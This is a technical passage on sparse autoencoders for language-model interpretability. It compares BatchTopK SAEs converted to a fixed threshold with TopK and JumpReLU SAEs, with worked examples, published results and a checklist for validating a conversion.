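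A direct test would freeze all the weights of a converted SAE, learn only the $m$ thresholds, and adjust $\lambda$ to keep the average L0 at $k$, because otherwise the error could fall simply because more latents fire. Measuring NMSE and CE degradation on new text with the learned thresholds and with the global threshold would then show how much worse the global threshold performs.

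## How closely the converted model matches the trained one

Conversion does not change the encoder or decoder weights, so a converted SAE can differ from the trained one only in which latents fire. Losing a few weak latents hardly changes a reconstruction, but it matters when the SAE is used to identify which latents are active on a given token.

### Four kinds of match

To compare the two versions, run the same held-out inputs through the SAE twice, once with the batch selector and once with the fixed threshold. For input $i$, let $S_i$ be the set of latents that BatchTopK activates and $T_i$ the set that the threshold activates. Let $r_j$ and $r_j^{\theta}$ be latent $j$'s firing rates under BatchTopK and under the threshold. Conversion may preserve any of the following:

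- Mean L0. The average size of $T_i$, divided by $k$, should be 1.
- Reconstruction. The ratio of the two NMSEs should be 1, and the difference between the two CE degradations should be 0.
- Firing rates. The total change, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j |r_j^{\theta} - r_j|$, should be 0. The per-latent thresholds that Levinson used aim for this.
- The exact set of active latents on each input. The Jaccard index divides the number of latents active under both rules by the number active under at least one:

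$$J_i = \frac{|S_i \cap T_i|}{|S_i \cup T_i|} .$$

Its average over inputs should be 1.

If the trained and converted models activate the same latents on every input, everything else matches too, because both rules leave the kept values unchanged. If each latent's firing rate matches, so does the mean L0, which is the sum of those rates. However, models with the same mean L0 can have different firing rates, and models with the same firing rates can activate different latents on a given input.

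With a single global threshold, one set always contains the other, just as with two different batches, so $J_i$ is the smaller count divided by the larger. If BatchTopK activates 30 latents on an input and the threshold activates 32, $J_i$ is 0.94.

The two small batches from the earlier example show how the measures can come apart. The threshold is 0.85.

| Batch | Input | Active with BatchTopK | Active with the threshold | Jaccard index |
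|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | C′ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The fixed threshold activates exactly two latents per input on average over the five distinct inputs, and 2.17 over the six rows, where B appears twice. Latent 2 fires on four of the six rows under both BatchTopK and the threshold. However, the two rules activate different sets of latents on two of the six rows, and the average Jaccard index between their active sets is 0.81.

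If the decoder columns are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error over the six rows is 3.56 with BatchTopK and 2.24 with the threshold. The threshold's error is lower partly because it keeps 13 values, while BatchTopK keeps 12. Dropping one of the 0.9s that the threshold keeps would equalize the counts and raise its error to 3.05, still below 3.56.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives an extreme example of sets of active latents that have the same L0 but little overlap. The paper's SAEs add random noise to the pre-activations before TopK selects the latents. Baker and Li passed the same token through the same trained SAE twice, and TopK activated exactly 256 of the 2,048 latents each time. At one noise level, the average Jaccard index between the two sets was only 0.109. Two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.067, from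 the formula $k/(2m-k)$, where $k$ is the number of active latents and $m$ is the total number of latents.

The sets were unstable because many pre-activations lie close to the cut-off. In an SAE trained without noise, Baker and Li found a median gap of 0.0001 between the last value kept and the first one dropped, while the smallest noise they could apply had a standard deviation of 0.05. Conversion is much less disruptive because it moves the cut-off without changing the pre-activations.

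### The batch selector against the threshold

Bussmann and colleagues compared the batch selector with a fixed threshold on GPT-2 Small in 2024, when they first presented BatchTopK. They estimated the threshold by averaging batch cut-offs, and included TopK SAEs in the comparison. BatchTopK SAEs performed slightly better with the threshold than with the batch selector. The researchers had run only one sweep of settings, however, and warned that their results might be a fluke of their implementation or set-up. Their later paper used the threshold at inference but didn't repeat the comparison.

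Elimadi's six SAEs for GPT-2 Small provide an independent repeat. The mean squared error was lower with the threshold in all six.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Seed | Error, batch selector | Error, threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 | 1.1624 | 1.1546 | −0.67% |
| Standard | 43 | 1.1579 | 1.1511 | −0.59% |
| Standard | 44 | 1.1601 | 1.1526 | −0.65% |
| Robust | 42 | 1.1301 | 1.1262 | −0.35% |
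| Robust | 43 | 1.1295 | 1.1265 | −0.27% |
| Robust | 44 | 1.1284 | 1.1254 | −0.27% |

Elimadi gives no L0 for the threshold alongside these errors, so the improvement could come from a small increase in the number of active latents. In the first standard SAE, the inputs are scaled to length $\sqrt{768}$ and the final training loss is 0.0877 per dimension, a squared error of about 67 per input. If the decoder columns were perpendicular, a latent at the threshold of 0.785 would reduce that error by $0.785^2 \approx 0.62$, or 0.9%. An average of 0.7 extra latents per input would therefore produce the whole improvement. This estimate is rough because the errors in the table are measured on the original activations, before scaling.

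### Is the batch cut-off a noisy threshold?

BatchTopK's developers explain their result by describing the batch cut-off as a noisier version of the same threshold. In the idealized case of perpendicular columns, this noise should make the fixed threshold better. Dropping a value $z$ adds $z^2$ to the squared error, so a fixed threshold $\theta$ drops only values that add less than $\theta^2$. BatchTopK also drops values that add more than $\theta^2$ when a batch's cut-off is above $\theta$, and keeps values that would add less when the cut-off is below it. At the same average L0, the fixed threshold therefore can't have a higher squared error.

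The size of the gain depends on how far the cut-off moves. Let $s$ be the typical number of latents that an input gains or loses as the cut-off varies between batches. To second order, BatchTopK's extra error per input is

$$\text{extra error} \approx \frac{\theta\, s^2}{m\,g(\theta)},$$

where $m\,g(\theta)$ is the slope of L0 in the threshold from earlier. Suppose that raising the threshold by 1% removes 2% of the active latents. The slope is then $2k/\theta$, and the extra error becomes $\theta^2 s^2 / 2k$. The next table applies this to Elimadi's first standard SAE, with the earlier guesses of 20 for the standard deviation of L0 and 0.1 for the correlation within a text.

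| A batch of 4,096 tokens from | Latents gained or lost, $s$ | Gain from a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 unrelated texts | 0.3 | 0.0014% |
| Four texts | 3.2 | 0.14% |
| One text | 6.3 | 0.57% |

With well-shuffled batches, removing the noise would reduce the error by only about 0.001%, far too little to explain Elimadi's results. With only a few texts per batch, the predicted gain is of the right order of magnitude, but averaging the cut-offs then also tends to let too many latents fire. The 0.6 extra latents estimated earlier for single-text batches would reduce the error by about another 0.5%.

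Elimadi calculated error bars from blocks of 1,024 consecutive tokens, which suggests that the evaluation data stayed in order, but he doesn't describe the batches used for selection. It's also unclear how the developers' batches were put together in the original comparison, because with 4,096 shuffled tokens the noise would be too small to see on a plot. Their explanation may be correct, but neither comparison separates the effect of the noise from the effect of a difference in L0. A cleaner test would be to set the threshold so that the average L0 on the test data is exactly $k$, then vary the number of texts in each batch. If the explanation is right, the threshold's advantage should shrink as each batch draws on more texts.

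### Swapping TopK and BatchTopK

BatchTopK's developers also swapped the selectors after training, running a TopK-trained SAE with BatchTopK and a BatchTopK-trained SAE with TopK, and both performed poorly. The developers concluded that the selector affects what the SAE learns, so BatchTopK's advantage doesn't come merely from picking larger activations at the end.

This isn't evidence against conversion, which changes the model much less. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, TopK uses 4,096 cut-offs and BatchTopK uses one. In the first batch of the worked example, TopK's cut-offs are 4.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 2.5 for C, while BatchTopK uses 2.0 for all three. Conversion replaces that single cut-off with a fixed number very close to it. If the earlier guess about the variation in L0 is right, switching a BatchTopK SAE to TopK typically adds or removes 20 latents on an input, while switching it to a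 fixed threshold adds or removes 0.3, provided the batch is large and well mixed.

Later results suggest that even switching to or from TopK after training can do little harm. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using $k = 64$. They then ran each SAE with TopK and with one fixed threshold, chosen to give an average L0 of 64.

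When the TopK-trained SAE was run with the threshold instead of TopK, the share of variance it explained fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so the unexplained share rose by 4.6%. The BatchTopK-trained SAE explained only 0.0013 more of the variance with the threshold than with TopK. If its unexplained share is similar to that of the TopK-trained SAE, running it with TopK instead of the threshold increases the error by about 1%. Balagansky and colleagues did not consider the difference between TopK and the threshold significant for any of their SAEs.

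These results are hard to reconcile with the poor performance on GPT-2 Small. The two experiments used different models, numbers of latents and values of $k$, and any of these could explain the difference. The selector used in training clearly has some lasting effect, but the size of that effect seems to vary a lot between SAEs. The Gemma experiment also doesn't test conversion directly, because it never runs the BatchTopK SAE with the batch selector.

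An earlier experiment helps to explain why TopK-trained SAEs lose more from a threshold. Gao and colleagues ran them with a range of thresholds and compared the results with TopK at the same average L0. The two rules reconstructed equally well when the average was below the SAE's training value, but the threshold did worse above it. A threshold that gives an average of $k$ lets many inputs activate more than $k$ latents, which never happens when training with TopK. Adding a second TopK loss with a larger $k$ during training nearly eliminated the gap. BatchTopK varies the number of active latents per input from the start of training.

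### L0 after conversion

The batch selector fixes the average L0 at $k$ on any data that has enough positive pre-activations. With a fixed threshold, the average is instead

$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(z_j \ge \theta),$$

and it changes whenever the distribution of pre-activations changes. Even on familiar text, it may miss the target slightly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives target and realised L0 side by side for three kinds of SAE that train with batch-level selection. Besides ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs, it includes Temporal SAEs, which train some latents to change slowly from token to token. The target is 20, and both the training and test text come from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text.

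| Language model | Ordinary BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 19.0 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

All six averages are below the target, by 0.5% to 5%. The developers removed beginning-of-sequence positions in training. If the test data included those positions and they activated no latents, they would lower the average by only 0.08 in texts of 256 tokens. A lagging threshold is a more plausible cause of the larger shortfalls. The training code stores the threshold as a running average that gives each new cut-off a weight of 0.001, so the threshold stays too high while the cut-off is falling. If a 1% rise in the threshold removes 2% of the active latents, a threshold 2.5% too high would explain a 5% shortfall.

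An error of this size matters more than the choice between the batch selector and the threshold. By the estimate above, losing 5% of 32 latents would raise the error in Elimadi's standard SAE by about 1.5%, which is at least twice the improvement from using the threshold.

The new design in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets each latent's contribution fade over later tokens. It overshot the target instead, with an average of 22.3 active latents per token on Pythia and 22.6 on Gemma. Its training batches contained whole sequences rather than shuffled tokens. This makes the cut-off vary more between batches, and averaging variable cut-offs can set the threshold too low. But this effect seems too small to add more than two latents, so the overshoot probably has another cause.

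The same paper describes the thresholded form as equivalent to batch selection. The equivalence is exact for a single batch if the threshold lies between the smallest kept value and the largest dropped one. It is a good approximation for large, well-mixed batches of data like the training data, since their cut-offs barely vary. It doesn't hold for small batches, batches from one text or data from a new source, because BatchTopK adjusts its cut-off to each batch and a fixed threshold can't.

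### Data unlike the training data

In the earlier example, an average of 40 latents per token exceed the threshold on computer code. The converted SAE activates all of them, as BatchTopK does in training, where code makes up only a small part of each batch. In a batch of pure code, BatchTopK would activate an average of only 32 per token. The converted SAE therefore matches the training behavior more closely than BatchTopK would on such a batch, although its L0 is further from $k$. It also lets a researcher see that code activates more latents, a difference that BatchTopK would hide if batches were sorted by domain.

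Activating more latents does not necessarily harm reconstruction. Balagansky and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training and found that BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better as the number rose from 128 to 512, beyond the largest $k$ used in training. They suggest this may be because the number of active latents already varies during training.

Too few active latents may be a bigger problem. When the same researchers reduced L0 in a BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 128, more of its latents fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. On text where few pre-activations reach the threshold, some rare latents that work normally elsewhere may therefore seem dead. These experiments changed the selector but not the text, so they show how the SAE performs at a different L0 but don't measure how much L0 changes on new text.

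The average L0 over one short prompt is weak evidence of whether the threshold is right. Under the earlier guesses for the variation and correlation of L0, the average over a 20-token prompt has a standard deviation of 7.6 latents around the target of 32. The beginning-of-sequence token also affects the average more in a short prompt. If it activates one latent and the other tokens average 32, it lowers the overall average by 1.6 in a 20-token prompt but only 0.2 in a 128-token text. A set of short prompts can therefore have a lower L0 than the calibration data even if everything works correctly.

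Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE used very few latents on beginning-of-sequence tokens, but its training data included those tokens. An SAE trained without them is unlikely to learn a direction for their activation, and the fixed threshold does not limit how many latents can fire on them. If training excluded these tokens, it is safest to exclude them at inference too, or at least to measure their L0 and error separately.

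Without scaling, and ignoring biases, an input vector with ten times the usual norm has pre-activations ten times as large. On the slope assumed above, about 100 times as many latents would exceed the threshold, or 3,200 instead of 32. This estimate is unreliable so far outside the usual range, but the count would still be far above 32. BatchTopK would activate a similar number for this input in a large mixed batch, but only 32 if the input were processed alone. Elimadi avoids this problem by scaling every input to the same norm.

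**Noisy inputs.** Baker and Li tested SAEs with noise that disturbed the pre-activations. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 at 256 at every noise level, while JumpReLU SAEs with the same target had an average L0 from 122 to 331. But at the lowest noise level, the sets of latents active in two passes of the same token had an average Jaccard index of 0.71 for JumpReLU, compared with 0.21 for BatchTopK. A threshold can thus keep many more of the same latents active even when it doesn't hold L0 at its target. The JumpReLU SAEs learned their thresholds during the noisy training, so a converted BatchTopK SAE wouldn't necessarily do as well.

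### Checking a conversion on held-out data

The following checks are ordered from least to most demanding. They require tokens not used to train the model or estimate the threshold, shuffled across texts and grouped into batches of the training size. If L0 has a standard deviation of 20, its average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.06 latents.

1. Process some inputs alone and then in a large batch, as before. If their active latents differ, the batch selector is still on or the input scaling depends on the batch.

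2. Compare the average L0 with $k$. A result many times too large points to a threshold that is still at its starting value or to wrongly scaled inputs. A steady miss of a few percent suggests a lagging running average, padding in the calibration data, or calibration batches that mixed too few texts. Choosing the threshold again from the pooled pre-activations should fix a small miss.

3. Measure NMSE with both rules on the same tokens. The results should differ by well under 1%. If the threshold gives a clearly higher error even though L0 is right, check whether someone rescaled the decoder columns after training, and look for a few inputs with enormous errors. If it gives a clearly lower error, make sure that it isn't using more latents.

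4. Measure CE degradation with both rules. This test needs whole texts, so use many at once for the batch selector. Even 32 texts of 128 tokens leave the cut-off noisy enough to change about 1.2 latents per input. If NMSE matches and CE degradation doesn't, the rules probably differ at a few positions that matter greatly to later layers, and the beginning-of-sequence token is the first place to look.

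5. Compare firing rates, if the work involves counting how often latents fire. Latents with only a handful of firings will differ by chance. Large differences among common latents, despite a correct average L0, suggest that the BatchTopK run sorted texts by type and so used a different cut-off for each type.

6. Calculate the Jaccard index, if the work depends on the active latents for individual inputs. With one global threshold, each input's smaller set should lie inside the larger one. If each set contains a latent that the other lacks, the two runs didn't use the same pre-activations. If the sets are nested but the average is low, reshuffle the inputs and compare BatchTopK with itself. On the noise explanation, two BatchTopK runs should agree with each other less well than either agrees with the threshold. If the threshold agrees less well, it is probably in the wrong place.

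7. Repeat the L0 and error measurements on the data for the intended use, separately for each domain, text length and range of input lengths. A moderate rise in L0 with a stable error suggests that the new data simply need more latents. If L0 and the error both rise sharply, the inputs probably lie outside what the SAE learned to reconstruct, and raising the threshold to bring L0 back to $k$ would only hide the problem.

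## Comparison with TopK, which needs no threshold

A TopK SAE needs none of these checks, because it has no threshold to estimate and gives an input the same code in any batch. However, it uses k latents for every input, whether simple or complicated. BatchTopK varies the number of latents per input, but researchers then have to convert the SAE to a fixed threshold and check the result.

Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU with TopK, which guarantees that no active latent has a negative value. Exactly k latents are therefore active only if at least k pre-activations are positive. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

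### How much a flexible budget should help

With perpendicular decoder columns of length one, TopK can at best equal BatchTopK's total error. The earlier formula for the cost of a noisy cut-off gives a rough size for the gain, since TopK is the same as BatchTopK with one input per batch. Take Elimadi's first standard SAE, with a threshold of 0.785 and k = 32, and keep the guess of 20 for the standard deviation of L0. TopK's extra error per input is then

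$$\frac{\theta^2 s^2}{2k} = \frac{0.785^2 \times 20^2}{2 \times 32} \approx 3.9 ,$$

or about 6% of that SAE's squared error of 67. This is only a guide. The formula assumes small changes in the number of active latents, and 20 is a large change when the average is 32. It also applies both selectors to the same weights, whereas a TopK SAE can adapt to its own selector during training.

### The 2024 experiments

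Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK and TopK SAEs on the residual streams of two language models and reported that BatchTopK reconstructs better. The residual stream is the vector to which each layer of a model adds its output.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 12 |
| Latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 | 16,384 |
| k | 16, 32 and 64 | 16, 32 and 64 |

Each SAE trained on one billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in batches of 4,096. The optimizer was Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 throughout.

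With k = 32 on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower NMSE and CE degradation than TopK across the four dictionary sizes, though there may have been an exception, since the plot's caption includes the word "largely". With 12,288 latents, BatchTopK did better on both measures at all three values of k. It also beat TopK at every k on Gemma. Results against JumpReLU in the same paper were more mixed.

Bussmann and colleagues published these results as plots without a table, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The GPT-2 plots cover six of the twelve possible combinations of size and k.

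The GPT-2 settings match those of the single sweep in the original forum post, *BatchTopK: a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*. Testing on Gemma as well makes a fluke less likely, but the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. TopK and BatchTopK also shared a learning rate and an auxiliary loss designed for TopK, so neither had settings tuned specifically for it. In the forum post's version of that loss, a latent counted as dead after five batches without firing, or about 20,000 tokens, compared with 10 million tokens in Gao and colleagues' work.

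BatchTopK and TopK had the same L0 during training. The paper prescribes the fixed threshold for inference, but it doesn't state whether the plotted scores use it and reports no L0 for the converted SAEs. If the threshold let through slightly more than k latents on average, BatchTopK would have had a small unfair advantage.

A scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 suggests how large that advantage might be. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, raising k by 1% lowers NMSE by about 0.16% under this law. If the same slope holds for GPT-2 and Gemma, an L0 that was 5% too high would account for a gap of roughly 0.8% in NMSE.

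The choice of selector probably doesn't change which design wins. In the forum post, BatchTopK already outperformed TopK with the batch selector.

### Comparisons on other models

In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference in reconstruction on an image model. They trained SAEs on DINOv3, which divides an image into small patches and processes each as a token. Each SAE had 16,384 latents in ten nested groups and was trained with the Matryoshka objective on 100 million patch tokens from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

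Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on the image model by replacing the activations at one layer with the reconstructions and running a fixed image classifier on the output. The KL divergence in the table measures how much the classifier's predicted probabilities changed.

| Selector | Target k | Average L0 | NMSE | Dead latents | KL divergence | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
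| TopK | 16 | 16.00 | 0.32 | 529 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BatchTopK | 16 | 16.04 | 0.32 | 230 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| TopK | 32 | 32.00 | 0.26 | 472 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 32.12 | 0.26 | 191 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The L0 values match closely. Doubling k lowers NMSE from 0.32 to 0.26, so the 0.12 extra latents at k = 32 should lower it by only about 0.0003, too little to show in the table. Zhang and colleagues don't say which selector they used to score BatchTopK, but the L0 values suggest a fixed threshold, because the batch selector would have given exactly 16 and 32 if enough pre-activations were positive.

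BatchTopK left less than half as many dead latents as TopK, but its KL divergence was slightly worse. Rounding to two decimals could hide a reconstruction gain of 1% or 2%, though probably not one of 6%. The nested training objective might also have reduced the difference between the two selectors, and the paper has no comparison without it.

Baker and Li found a much larger advantage for BatchTopK on a one-layer language model. Their noiseless baseline SAEs explained 90.02% of the variance with TopK and 95.08% with BatchTopK, so BatchTopK roughly halved the unexplained variance. They trained each design with 13 random seeds and the scores barely varied, so chance differences between training runs can't account for the gap.

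Both baselines had a target of 256 active latents, but Baker and Li don't report the measured L0 for BatchTopK. They write that both selectors fix sparsity by construction, which implies that they used the batch selector, but their code builds on dictionary_learning, which applies the fixed threshold by default. Either way, a small mismatch in L0 couldn't explain such a large gap.

Unusual settings are a more likely reason. The SAEs had only 2,048 latents, so one in eight was active on each token, compared with one in 384 in the GPT-2 example. The TopK baseline also used its latents very unevenly. About 75% of them fired on less than 1.25% of tokens, so the other 500 or so made up at least 237 of the 256 active latents on an average token. Those latents each fired on nearly half of all tokens, on average. Most researchers want a much sparser code from an SAE, so the result may not generalize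 to SAEs with k = 32.

When Baker and Li added noise before selection, most of BatchTopK's advantage over TopK disappeared. BatchTopK explained 76.9% of the variance at the lowest noise level, compared with 74.9% for TopK, and slightly less than TopK at the highest. TopK's choice of latents was a little more stable at the lowest noise level, with an average Jaccard index of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for BatchTopK.

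Poor use of latents may also explain part of TopK's disadvantage elsewhere. In Naihin and Stambler's short runs with the standard encoder, most of TopK's latents died, and BatchTopK's NMSE was 23% lower than TopK's. Cosine scoring kept most of TopK's latents alive, and the gap shrank to 5%. This is close to the 6% estimated above for flexible budgets, but that could be a coincidence because cosine scoring changes more than the number of dead latents. Bussmann and colleagues don't report how many latents died, so it's unclear how much of their improvement came from adapting to each input.

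The largest set of comparable SAEs gives little reason to prefer one selector over the other. *SAEBench* includes TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. It compares designs over a range of L0 values because many of its measures depend strongly on sparsity. A March 2025 summary of *SAEBench* reports that TopK, BatchTopK and three other designs were often hard to tell apart.

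These SAEs also come from dictionary_learning, so the BatchTopK scores probably use the threshold. The benchmark's main measure of reconstruction is the share of loss recovered, and a gain of a few percent in NMSE would be easy to miss on that measure. Such a gain in reconstruction may or may not make the latents more useful, a question that also arises in comparisons with JumpReLU.

### Running a TopK SAE with a fixed threshold

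A researcher can also train an SAE with TopK and apply a fixed threshold afterward, which lets the number of active latents vary without batch selection. Gao and colleagues tested this threshold as part of a wider experiment in which they also changed k after training.

Raising k slightly above its training value continued to reduce the reconstruction error. Raising it further made the error substantially worse, although the language model's loss was affected less. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the k used in training.

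The effect of one extra latent shows how this can happen. Suppose a reconstruction leaves an error $e$. Adding a latent with value $z_j$ and a decoder column $d_j$ of length one changes the squared error by

$$\|e - z_j d_j\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = z_j^2 - 2 z_j\,(d_j \cdot e).$$

The extra latent helps only if $d_j \cdot e$ is greater than $z_j / 2$. A latent with $z_j = 1.0$ and $d_j \cdot e = 0.3$ raises the squared error by 0.4, because most of what it adds is already in the reconstruction. TopK training doesn't correct this, since a latent ranked below k on an input gets no gradient from that input's reconstruction error. In a discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues note that the value just below the cut-off is almost always still clearly positive, so a low threshold would admit many latents ranked below k.

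The threshold fell behind TopK only when the average L0 exceeded its training value, and training with a second TopK loss nearly closed the gap. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the reconstruction error with k active latents, an example of the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

For k = 32, the second term also trains the SAE to reconstruct with 128 latents. The SAE then works with either a fixed count or a fixed threshold, but its error at k is slightly higher than an ordinary TopK SAE's, so Gao and colleagues recommended training a separate SAE for each k.

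Choosing a threshold for a TopK SAE takes as much care as choosing one for BatchTopK. In the worked example with k = 2, the smallest values that TopK keeps are 4.0 on A, 1.0 on B and 2.5 on C. Yin and colleagues used the average of these smallest values as a starting point, which here gives a threshold of 2.5. At that threshold, A has three active latents, C has two and B has none, for an average of 1.67. A threshold between 1.0 and 2.0, chosen from the pooled pre-activations, gives the intended average of 2.

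That second threshold keeps the same six values that BatchTopK would keep. Thresholding a TopK SAE at its training L0 is therefore nearly the same as switching it to the BatchTopK selector. Earlier results for such switches ranged from poor performance on GPT-2 Small to a small loss on Gemma 2 2B, so anyone who thresholds a TopK SAE should measure the effect on that SAE.

### Choosing between them

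TopK is the better choice when there are no suitable calibration data, or when the inputs may differ greatly from those used in training. A fixed threshold might let thousands of latents through on an input vector with an unusually large norm, while TopK never allows more than k. This limit prevents a single input from overwhelming an analysis, though the reconstruction of that input may still be poor. TopK also suits short trial runs, because a running threshold may not have settled by the time they end.

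A fixed count also simplifies storage. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, a program can store each active latent as a two-byte index and a two-byte value, so each token takes 128 bytes. A converted BatchTopK SAE needs about the same space on average, but its records vary in length. Storing them in a fixed-width table with room for 80 latents per token would take 2.5 times as much space.

BatchTopK is preferable to TopK when the reconstruction itself matters, for example when a researcher runs the rest of a language model on it, and when the inputs vary widely in complexity. In the 2024 results, BatchTopK did better for this purpose at equal L0. Of the two, only BatchTopK can show how many latents different inputs need.

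A converted BatchTopK SAE also has an advantage when a latent serves as a detector, because the latent fires whenever its own pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold. TopK removes the influence of other inputs, but latents still compete within each input. On input A, TopK switches off the third latent at 3.0 because two others are stronger, yet it could keep that latent at 1.0 on an input where the others are weaker. A warning based on the latent could therefore fail on a complicated input that matches it strongly.

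The same competition affects experiments that change one feature of an input and encode it again. If the change raises a new latent into the top k, another latent drops out, even if its own pre-activation hasn't changed. With a threshold, that latent would stay active.

For work that needs none of these properties, a small difference in error may not justify the extra conversion step. Zhang and colleagues used their SAEs to select training images that cover rare visual concepts. They chose TopK with k = 32 for its overall balance of sparsity, reconstruction and effect on the image model, even though BatchTopK had fewer dead latents.

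## Comparison with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent

A converted BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE whose thresholds are all equal. During training, BatchTopK's cut-off is determined by the number of activations it keeps per batch, while JumpReLU learns each latent's threshold $\theta_j$ by gradient descent, together with the encoder and decoder.

### The penalty and the missing gradient

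The loss of Rajamanoharan and colleagues adds a price $\lambda$ for each active latent to the squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} H(z_j - \theta_j),$$

where the step function $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The sum is simply L0. A strong activation costs no more than a weak one, so the penalty doesn't shrink activations as L1 does.

Like the batch cut-off, $\theta_j$ gets no gradient from the loss on a single batch. But the loss averaged over all possible inputs changes smoothly with $\theta_j$, because raising $\theta_j$ a little switches latent $j$ off on a small share of inputs.

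Training estimates the slope of that average with a straight-through estimator. The SAE still applies the exact step function to compute its output. When the program computes gradients, it replaces the step's derivative with an invented one:

$$\frac{\partial H(z_j - \theta_j)}{\partial \theta_j} \;\to\; \begin{cases} -1/\varepsilon & \text{if } |z_j - \theta_j| < \varepsilon/2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

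The derivative of the latent's activation gets the same treatment, with $-\theta_j/\varepsilon$ in place of $-1/\varepsilon$. On a batch of $N$ inputs, the gradient for $\theta_j$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{i \,:\, |z_{ij} - \theta_j| < \varepsilon/2} \Big( 2\theta_j\, d_j \cdot (x_i - \hat{x}_i) - \lambda \Big).$$

Only inputs with a pre-activation inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold contribute. For each of them, the formula compares how much the latent improves the reconstruction with the sparsity penalty for activating it.

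Latent 2 from the worked example has pre-activations of 4.0, 1.0, 2.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the five distinct inputs. With a threshold of 0.85, a window of width 0.4, $\lambda = 1$ and perpendicular decoder columns of length one, the window runs from 0.65 to 1.05 and contains the 1.0 and the 0.7. The SAE keeps the 1.0, so no error remains along $d_2$ on that input, and the input's term in the gradient is $0 - 1 = -1$. The SAE drops the 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.7 and a term of $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.19$. The gradient is $(-1 + 0.19)/(5 \times 0.4) \approx -0.4$, so gradient descent raises the threshold toward $\sqrt{\lambda} = 1$, the best value in this idealized case.

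The estimate is noisy if the window is narrow, because few pre-activations fall inside it, and biased if the window is wide, because it then includes pre-activations far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for inputs scaled to a mean squared length of one.

A rough calculation shows that this window supplies little data. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE has 12,288 latents, an L0 of 32 and thresholds near the 0.785 that Elimadi estimated for BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small. At the smaller input scale, 0.785 becomes 0.028, and the window's width is 3.5% of that. If raising the threshold by 1% removes 2% of the active latents, an average of 0.75 pre-activations fall in each latent's window per batch of 4,096 inputs. The threshold of a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would get a gradient about once in 350 steps.

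The L0 penalty acts on the thresholds alone. The encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct, as in BatchTopK.

### Anthropic's 2025 variant

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic changed this recipe. Their loss replaces the step function with a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1:

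$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_j \tanh\big(c\, a_j \|d_j\|\big) + \lambda_P \sum_j \max(0,\ \theta_j - z_j)\,\|d_j\| .$$

With their setting of $c = 4$ and a decoder column of length one, the penalty reaches 0.38 of its maximum at an activation of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5 and 0.999 at 1.0. It is therefore close to a count for strong activations and barely shrinks them. For weak activations, the penalty still increases with the activation, so its gradient pushes both the encoder and the threshold toward switching the latent off.

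The last term, the pre-act loss, applies a small penalty to latents that don't fire. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful against dead latents. The formula above follows Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in using the pre-activation $z_j$, but Conerly and colleagues use the activation $a_j$, which is zero when a latent doesn't fire. Their version therefore mainly lowers the threshold, while the version with $z_j$ also raises the pre-activation.

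Conerly and colleagues also use a far wider window, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for inputs with an average length of $\sqrt{d}$. For activations with 768 entries, this is about 72 times the original width after adjusting for scale. Training adjusts the logarithm of each threshold, which starts at 0.1. The threshold itself therefore starts at about 1.1, and the window initially runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. The wider window gives the thresholds much more signal from each batch, but also more bias.

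To ease the start of training, the encoder biases begin at values that make about 10,000 latents fire per input, and $\lambda_S$ increases from zero over the entire run. Conerly and colleagues consider the bias initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but they caution that they did not test all of these decisions separately.

### The 2024 results

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower NMSE and lower CE degradation than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small at all three values of k. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower NMSE at every k, but it had lower CE degradation only at k = 16. At k = 32 and 64, JumpReLU's reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions less, even though they were further from the original activations.

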